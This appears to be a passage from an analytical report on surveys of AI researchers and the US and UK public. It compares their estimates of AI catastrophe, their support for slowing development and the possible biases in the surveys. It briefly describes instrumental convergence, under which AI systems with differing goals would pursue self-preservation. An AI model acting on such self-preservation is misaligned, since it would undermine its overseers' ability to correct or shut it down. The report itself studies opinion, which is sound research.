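So these experts' views on when to build AGI do go together with their views on risk. But the survey measured agreement with statements such as "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", not probabilities. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 3% could agree with that statement if she thinks others put it at 30%. Of the experts, 43% agreed that the risks are overstated and 78% that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

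The mix of people in the sample may account for part of the correlation. The safety researchers mostly wanted AGI "eventually, but not soon", whereas 36% of the industry respondents seem to have wanted rapid development. Both groups were small, with about 8 safety researchers and 14 people in industry, judging by the published percentages. The safety researchers averaged 1.57 for agreement that the risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 among academics. If they were also one standard deviation more cautious about timing than everyone else, that difference alone would produce a correlation of about 0.12. Field recruited most of them through a fellowship on AI safety, so their share of the sample doesn't indicate their share of the profession.

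Field argues that many sceptics don't know the arguments. One example is instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The paper's summary says that only 21% had heard of it, but the results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the term.

People who knew the idea better were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in this belief. Familiarity may not have changed their views, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. In the same survey, reading a short warning about AI or technology produced no clear change in beliefs. Teaching researchers the vocabulary of AI safety therefore seems unlikely to change many views on when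 to build AGI.

### Why researchers with notable estimates reject a slowdown

None of these surveys asked researchers who gave a notable estimate of catastrophe risk but did not want slower progress to explain why. Their reasons must be inferred from other answers, a few written comments and the arguments people in the field make in public.

Many researchers expect great benefits. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, and 48% of this group gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Someone with these views could accept a 5% risk for the benefits expected in the other 95% of cases, as in Charles Jones's economic model. But to reject even a short delay, they would also have to doubt that it would reduce the risk much, or think it would do great harm, such as deaths from diseases that AI could have cured.

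Others think the danger is real but distant. In Grace and colleagues' survey, 54% called Russell's problem very important or among the most important in the field, and 57% called it harder than other problems, but researchers did not generally think it more valuable to work on today. Similarly, 42% of Field's experts agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Slowing AI this year would seem premature to someone who expects AGI in 40 years.

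This reason should weaken if researchers come to expect powerful AI sooner. Researchers surveyed in 2022 saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2060, and those surveyed in 2023 saw the same chance by 2047. Repeating the question on speed would show whether support for slower progress has grown as the expected date has moved closer.

Fear of falling behind rivals is another reason. One of Field's experts complained that the United States was following Europe in restricting AI while "enemy nations" were already overtaking it. Anthropic's argument against a pause by a single company rests on a similar concern. But a race is also dangerous. The experts in the Delphi study estimated a 16.6% chance that competition between developers would lead to a catastrophic outcome within five years if nothing changed. Researchers who fear such a race have good reason to oppose a slowdown by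 one country or company and to support one that binds everybody.

Researchers answering the 2023 question on speed were told to assume that all projects would change speed equally, so a slowdown would not give rivals an advantage. Even so, only 35% chose slower progress. Many researchers probably have reasons other than competition for not choosing it, although some may have ignored the instruction because they found it unrealistic.

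A related doubt is whether governments would enforce a pause. Some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected restrictions on new AI models to come late, because governments usually regulate how people use a technology rather than its release. They weren't objecting to restrictions, but anyone who accepts their forecast will expect little from a campaign for a pause, since r in the decision rule is close to zero for a measure that governments won't enforce.

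Some safety researchers make a different argument, that they need capable systems to learn how to make such systems safe. A method that controls a weak model may fail on a strong one, and nobody can test it on a model that doesn't exist. On this view, a pause would delay the research it was meant to make time for. The argument is weaker if researchers still have a lot to learn from existing models. It is also weaker against a slowdown that restricts the training of larger models but not safety research. None of the surveys discussed here measured how many researchers accept the argument.

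Some researchers may also dismiss the case for a slowdown because of who makes it. In 2023, 55% of those surveyed thought that people's concerns about future AI risks were almost entirely or to a large extent due to misunderstandings of AI research. Researchers who think this can still have worries of their own, but they are unlikely to want policy to follow other people's concerns.

### Why researchers with low estimates may want rules

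Some researchers with low estimates want more done about safety. In 2023, 62% of researchers gave extremely bad outcomes a probability below 10%, and 70% wanted safety research to have a higher priority, so at least 32% must have held both views. At least 12% of all researchers wanted more safety research and gave extremely bad outcomes a probability below 5%.

The most obvious reason is concern about other harms. In Grace and colleagues' survey, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years. The figure was 73% for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations and 71% for worsening inequality. The scenario in which a powerful AI with badly set goals causes a catastrophe ranked seventh of 11 by the share of respondents who thought it deserved extreme concern.

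The written comments in Field's survey include the same worries. One expert considered companies that use AI unethically a more pressing danger than an evil AI. Another thought that people wrongly associate catastrophe with a rogue machine, when it could come from slow damage to society through fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons. Both could reasonably want strict rules while giving a low estimate of extinction risk. They would probably want rules such as limits on surveillance or automated weapons, rather than the halt to training larger models that someone who fears a rogue AI might want.

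An estimate may also be low because the researcher expects governments to act. Some forecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel thought AI was unlikely to kill a tenth of humanity because smaller disasters would first lead to protective rules. Suppose one of them puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% without such rules and 2% with them, and thinks the rules are nearly certain to come. Her overall estimate is then roughly 2%. She supports the rules because she thinks they remove 8 percentage points of risk, but her overall estimate doesn't show this. The first scenario used by Saeri and colleagues avoids this problem because it assumed no new measures.

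### Who answers the surveys

Most researchers who receive a survey about AI don't answer it. In 2023, AI Impacts got 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses, a response rate of 15%. Critics argue that people who worry about AI were more willing to answer, which pushed up the estimates. They also object that some respondents skipped the extinction questions or gave up halfway, and that the organisers might want to please their funders.

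AI Impacts responds convincingly to the concern about skipped questions. Most questions went to only a random part of the sample, which can look like skipping. But people answered on average 96% of the questions they saw, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Even if the 5% who left early were the least worried, and another 5% who were equally unworried skipped the extinction question, the median would still be 5%.

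Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds work on AI safety, funded the survey. Grace replies that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that the team spent about $100,000 of it on paying respondents to reduce bias. Her reply doesn't rule out an unconscious influence on the choice of questions, but the funding gives no reason to think that the answers are wrong.

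Bias in who took part is harder to rule out. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", not risk, and AI Impacts paid respondents $50 each to attract people with no special interest in the subject. Only 10% said the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had particularly interested them. Most importantly, researchers who had given the subject little or no thought gave the same median estimate as the whole sample, 5%, so concerned enthusiasts can't be the reason the median is so high.

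They may have a larger effect on the upper end. In the 2023 survey, researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9% for extinction or disempowerment. A table in the preprint also shows 71% of them giving extremely bad outcomes a probability above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little about the subject, but two figures in the table are probably swapped. The preprint gives both groups a median of 5% for those outcomes, which is impossible if 71% of one group were above 10%. With the figures switched back, the comparison would be 41% with 34%, which fits the 38% for the whole sample.

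Selection could considerably inflate the share of researchers who put extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more. If they were twice as likely to answer as everyone else, their true share would be about 31% rather than 47%, though that is still nearly a third of the field.

The bias in views on speed could run in either direction. If supporters of a slowdown were twice as likely to take part, their true share would be 21%, not the reported 35%. But there is also a little evidence that opponents of a slowdown are less willing to take part. In 2024, AI Impacts let people explain why they were declining, and two of the twelve who did so mentioned disliking what such research leads to, such as campaigns to slow AI. Industry researchers were also only 61% as likely to respond as the average invitee. Their median extinction estimate was the same as that of academics, but AI Impacts did not publish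 the preferred speed of industry researchers or of people who had thought little about the subject.

Selection can also distort the link between estimates and policy views. Suppose the two are unrelated, half of all researchers have high estimates, and half want a slowdown. If 10% of those who have low estimates and don't want a slowdown answer the survey, compared with 20% of everyone else, the respondents will show a correlation of −0.17. Researchers with high estimates would then seem less likely to want a slowdown, only because those with low estimates who don't want one replied less often.

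The newer surveys are more exposed to these problems. Saeri and colleagues recruited people with experience in AI risk and governance. They invited 826 people directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 took part. The other 109 participants came through a public sign-up form or professional networks. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteered may be more concerned than other experts. Field's response rate was about 10%, and he cautions that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

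An extreme example is the Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed with a question adapted from the one AI researchers answered in 2023. The audience's median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers. The question differed slightly, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys, but most of the gap is probably because people who fear extinction are more likely to attend a talk about it.

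The 1,300 employees of AI companies who called for tools to slow automated AI development in July 2026 also selected themselves. Their letter shows that some people inside the companies support slowing AI, but nobody knows what share of their colleagues agrees or what catastrophe estimates the signatories would give. The companies, or an outside organisation with access to staff lists, could find out by sending a short anonymous survey to a random sample of employees. They would need to ask only how likely a catastrophe is without new rules, what share of that risk a coordinated pause would remove, and whether the employee wants such a pause.

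## Why researchers and the public differ on the pace of AI

In a 2023 survey with the same questions for both groups, US voters thought an AI catastrophe was more likely than AI experts did, and they were also more supportive of slowing AI down. But the difference in risk estimates seems too small to explain much of the disagreement about pace, and the groups hardly differ on regulation. The best-supported explanation is that experts expect far more benefit from AI, although no survey discussed here has tested this against the alternatives.

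### The same questions for voters and experts

The survey appears in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues. In October 2023 they recruited 120 researchers who had published papers at three leading machine-learning conferences and 400 registered US voters. Usable answers came from 118 of the researchers and 396 of the voters. Respondents used a slider to estimate how likely each of 18 risks was within "the next decade or two" and rated how much damage it would do, from negligible to catastrophic. Three risks were existential: an AI-run dystopia, the collapse of civilisation and human extinction. The other 15 ranged from monopolies and biased hiring to a war between the United States and China.

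Voters rated the risks as more likely and more damaging than experts did. The difference in damage ratings was nearly 20 times its standard error, and the difference in likelihood ratings was nearly 8 times. Voters also gave existential risks higher probabilities than experts did, but both groups thought these risks were much less likely and more damaging than most of the others.

Respondents then chose whether to accelerate AI progress, maintain its rate, slow it down or pause it indefinitely. Voters chose slowing or pausing more often than experts did. The paper's text gives a test statistic for this difference but no percentages. If the test counted each respondent once, the gap in combined support for slowing and pausing could be at most about 39 percentage points. An indefinite pause is closer to a ban than the temporary pause in most polls, so some people who would back a six-month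 pause may have chosen "slow down" instead.

Some of the gap may have little to do with expertise. The experts came from around the world, 84% were men, and their average age was 32, while the voters were all American, about half were men, and their average age was 44. In Elsey and Moss's survey, older Americans and women were more supportive of a pause. But only 1.5% of the 8,000 experts invited took part, and the invitation's subject line mentioned "Societal-Scale AI Risks". If that attracted the more worried experts, the true gap is wider.

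Comparing the two groups doesn't show whether the voters with the highest extinction estimates were the ones who wanted AI slowed. If two groups differ on two unrelated opinions, there is an even chance that the differences will make the opinions look connected. The paper doesn't report whether estimates and preferred pace are linked within either group, but a researcher could check each group separately, because the public, anonymised data include both answers for each person.

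Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that voters who thought misuse of AI likely also tended to expect political and economic trouble, and that those who expected such trouble tended to expect catastrophe. Experts' estimates of these risks were less closely related. A voter's estimate of extinction risk may therefore reflect their general view of AI more than an expert's does.

### Whether the gap in estimates is large enough

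Other surveys from 2023 give a rough idea of the gap in catastrophe estimates. The public's mean and median estimates in the Rethink Priorities survey were both about 10 percentage points higher than those of the AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues, although the two questions were not identical. The direction of the gap is also uncertain, because the college graduates surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute initially gave a slightly lower median than its AI experts.

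Suppose each extra percentage point on a person's catastrophe estimate adds half a point to her chance of wanting slower progress. A 10-point gap in estimates would then produce only a 5-point gap in support for slower progress. The next table compares the speeds that researchers preferred with answers from the 2023 Public First poll, which also let people choose the current pace.

| Preferred pace, 2023 | AI researchers | US public |
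|---|---|---|
| Slower | 35% | 33% |
| About the same | 27% | 39% |
| Faster | 38% | 11% |

Researchers chose slower progress about as often as the public did. The two groups differed mainly in their support for faster progress, with a gap of 27 percentage points. Catastrophe estimates alone are unlikely to explain this gap, because each additional percentage point in the estimated chance of catastrophe would have to reduce support for faster progress by 2.7 points. At that rate, a rise of about 14 points in researchers' estimates would eliminate their support for faster progress.

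But the two questions were worded differently, and the comparison conflicts with the voters' clear preference for slowing in Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey. Those voters had just answered 36 questions about what could go wrong, and the question on pace asked what to do "about risks from advanced AI". The experts answered the same questions, but they had probably thought more about the subject beforehand and so had firmer views.

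### Newer surveys

Three newer comparisons cover risks and benefits in more detail, but none appears to include both a catastrophe estimate and a preferred pace from each group.

The largest survey of researchers is from University College London (UCL). *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 4,260 researchers surveyed in June and July 2024 and compares some of these answers with a 2023 survey of the UK public. Among the researchers, 9% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public. Fewer than 1% of researchers said they did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public.

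Researchers and the public chose the same three leading harms: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. 40% of researchers disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). Someone who likes the present pace could also disagree with that statement, so the 40% can't be compared with public support for a slowdown.

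When asked what one thing about AI worried them most, only 3% of the researchers named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control, which can concern the same danger. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam presents the 3% figure as a correction to headlines about extinction, but a researcher who puts extinction at 10% may still worry more about misinformation, which she already sees every day. Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned some kind of misuse or overuse, which slower research would do little to prevent.

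*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2025) compared 5,410 US adults with 1,013 experts who had written for or presented at AI conferences. Both surveys date from the second half of 2024. The table combines its main results with figures from a later chapter, *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*.

| Answer | AI experts | US adults |
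|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15% | 51% |
| AI is more likely to benefit them personally than harm them | 76% | 24% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| More worried that regulation will be too lax than excessive | 56% | About 60% |
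| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 53% | 62% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

The experts were far less concerned about AI than the public, yet almost as many worried that regulation would be too lax. Excluding the 21% of experts and 16% of adults who were unsure, about 70% of each group had this worry. A moderate link between concern about AI and worry about lax rules should have produced a visible difference. For example, if concerned people were 20 points more likely than others to worry about lax rules, the 36-point gap in concern would create a gap of about 7 points in that worry. The experts may have wanted rules for other reasons, or had different rules in mind.

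The newest comparison, *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), found that 91% of Anthropic's staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff, but 5% of US workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. A Korean-language summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults. It adds that, in Anthropic's economic model, the answers imply median US growth in 2030 of 17.1% for staff and 5.4% for adults. The main findings concern AI's abilities and the economy, and don't include catastrophe estimates or views on regulation.

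### Expected benefits

All three surveys suggest that experts expect more benefit from AI than the public does. Under the decision rule, an expert could therefore reject a slowdown that a voter with the same catastrophe estimate would support.

A 2025 study by Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, provides the best evidence that researchers and the public differ more over AI's benefits than over its risks. It sorted 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public by how they perceived those risks and benefits.

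| Profile | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

Similar shares of scientists (50%) and the public (47%) saw high risks in AI, but scientists were much more likely to see high benefits (62% compared with 26%). Many scientists evidently want AI even though they think it is dangerous.

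A result from the UCL survey supports the same conclusion. Researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable were more likely than other researchers to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% compared with 1%). They were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Because so few named those worries, they may not be the same people who wanted speed. Still, believing that AI will become very powerful seems to increase both hope and fear, and among these researchers it went with wanting faster development, the reverse of the pattern between experts and voters.

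People often judge a technology's benefits by how they feel about it (the affect heuristic), so expecting large benefits from AI may partly reflect a general liking for it. People who like AI are also presumably more likely to make a career of it.

### Knowledge and experience

Sacher and colleagues found that Anthropic's staff and US adults largely agreed about what AI can do now but disagreed about the future. This suggests that the public's lack of knowledge is not the main reason for the gap, since the groups should then disagree about current AI too. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, concludes that researchers tend to hold a "deficit model" of the public, in which people worry because they know too little.

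Of the staff, 59% said AI cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of adults who used it at work. People who have saved that much time may find it easier to imagine AI bringing large benefits, and perhaps large dangers too.

Knowing more about AI doesn't always make people less worried about it. In Pew's survey, 62% of experts expected AI to reduce the number of truck-driving jobs, compared with 33% of the public. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who knew more about AI were somewhat more supportive of regulating it.

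### Income and trust

People whose salaries depend on AI have a financial reason to oppose a slowdown, and the surveys offer some evidence that this affects their views. In Pew's survey, 39% of experts at private companies lacked confidence in AI companies, compared with 60% of academics. In the UCL survey, researchers in firms were also more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. However, people who already trusted the companies may have been more willing to work for them.

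Company salaries can't explain most of the difference in outlook. In the UCL sample, 77% of researchers worked at universities or research organisations. Even if everyone in the sample who thought the risks outweighed the benefits worked there, they would make up only about 12% of that group, compared with 28% of the UK public who held this view. Academics also benefit from interest in AI through grants and consulting, so a broader financial motive remains possible. O'Donovan and colleagues don't report whether researchers in firms wanted faster development than academics did.

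Greater trust in the companies is a weak explanation, since experts as a whole trust them only slightly more than the public does. The academics in Pew's survey were about as likely as the public to lack confidence in companies (60% and 59%). In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey, experts were also less likely than voters to want the companies to manage most of AI's risks (about 15% and 26%). *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) measured trust directly and compared 524 machine-learning researchers with the US public, but its data are from 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT.

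### Who expects to pay

Many members of the public expect AI to benefit others but harm them. Pew found that 43% of the public thought AI was more likely to harm than benefit them, compared with 15% of experts. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that respondents to an October 2026 survey of over 7,300 US adults expected AI to speed up economic growth but not to create jobs. In a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that 64% feared AI would cause job losses, the most common fear in every state.

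Staff at an AI company could have the same fear, since they expect AI to take over more of their own work. Sacher and colleagues found that people who expected AI to do more of their job also expected higher unemployment, and that this link was about equally strong in both groups. The staff may simply be more confident that they will personally benefit from the change.

Some of the harms people expect from AI are not financial. In September 2025, Wiblin interviewed Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at Pew. In his summary, he attributes the public's growing apprehension to fears that AI will weaken core human abilities and that nobody can control it. A person with these fears could want AI to slow down even if she were sure of keeping her job.

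The mix of men and women among the experts explains a little more of the gap. In Pew's survey, 63% of male experts and 36% of female experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States. With equal numbers of men and women, the experts' overall figure would be about 50% instead of 56%, still far above the public's 17%.

These surveys show which beliefs differ between the groups, but none tests whether those differences account for the disagreement about pace. A researcher could begin to test this with Gruetzemacher and colleagues' public data by predicting each person's preferred pace from group membership alone, then adding the person's 18 pairs of risk ratings to the model. If voters were 30 percentage points more likely than experts to want AI slowed or paused, and the gap fell to 24 points among people with the same ratings, perceived risk would account for 6 points of it.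 The same method could test the roles of perceived benefits and trust in companies, but this would require a new survey covering both topics in both groups.

### Where the groups agree

In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey, majorities of both voters and experts wanted international treaties, intergovernmental organisations and non-governmental organisations to manage most of the risks from advanced AI. Voters were warier than experts of giving the job to national governments. The result may overstate support for treaties, because people who wanted independent charities or scientific bodies in charge had to choose the same answer. In Lundgren and Tallberg's 2025 experiment, which compared national with international rules directly, Americans had no clear preference.

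The distrust of self-regulation is better established, because it also appears in Pew's survey. Researchers seem willing to accept some responsibility. In the UCL survey, two thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be accountable for the systems' effects, and a majority thought the technology industry had too much influence over research priorities. Holding developers responsible for harm does not necessarily slow AI down, so researchers who want faster progress can support it as readily as voters who want a pause.
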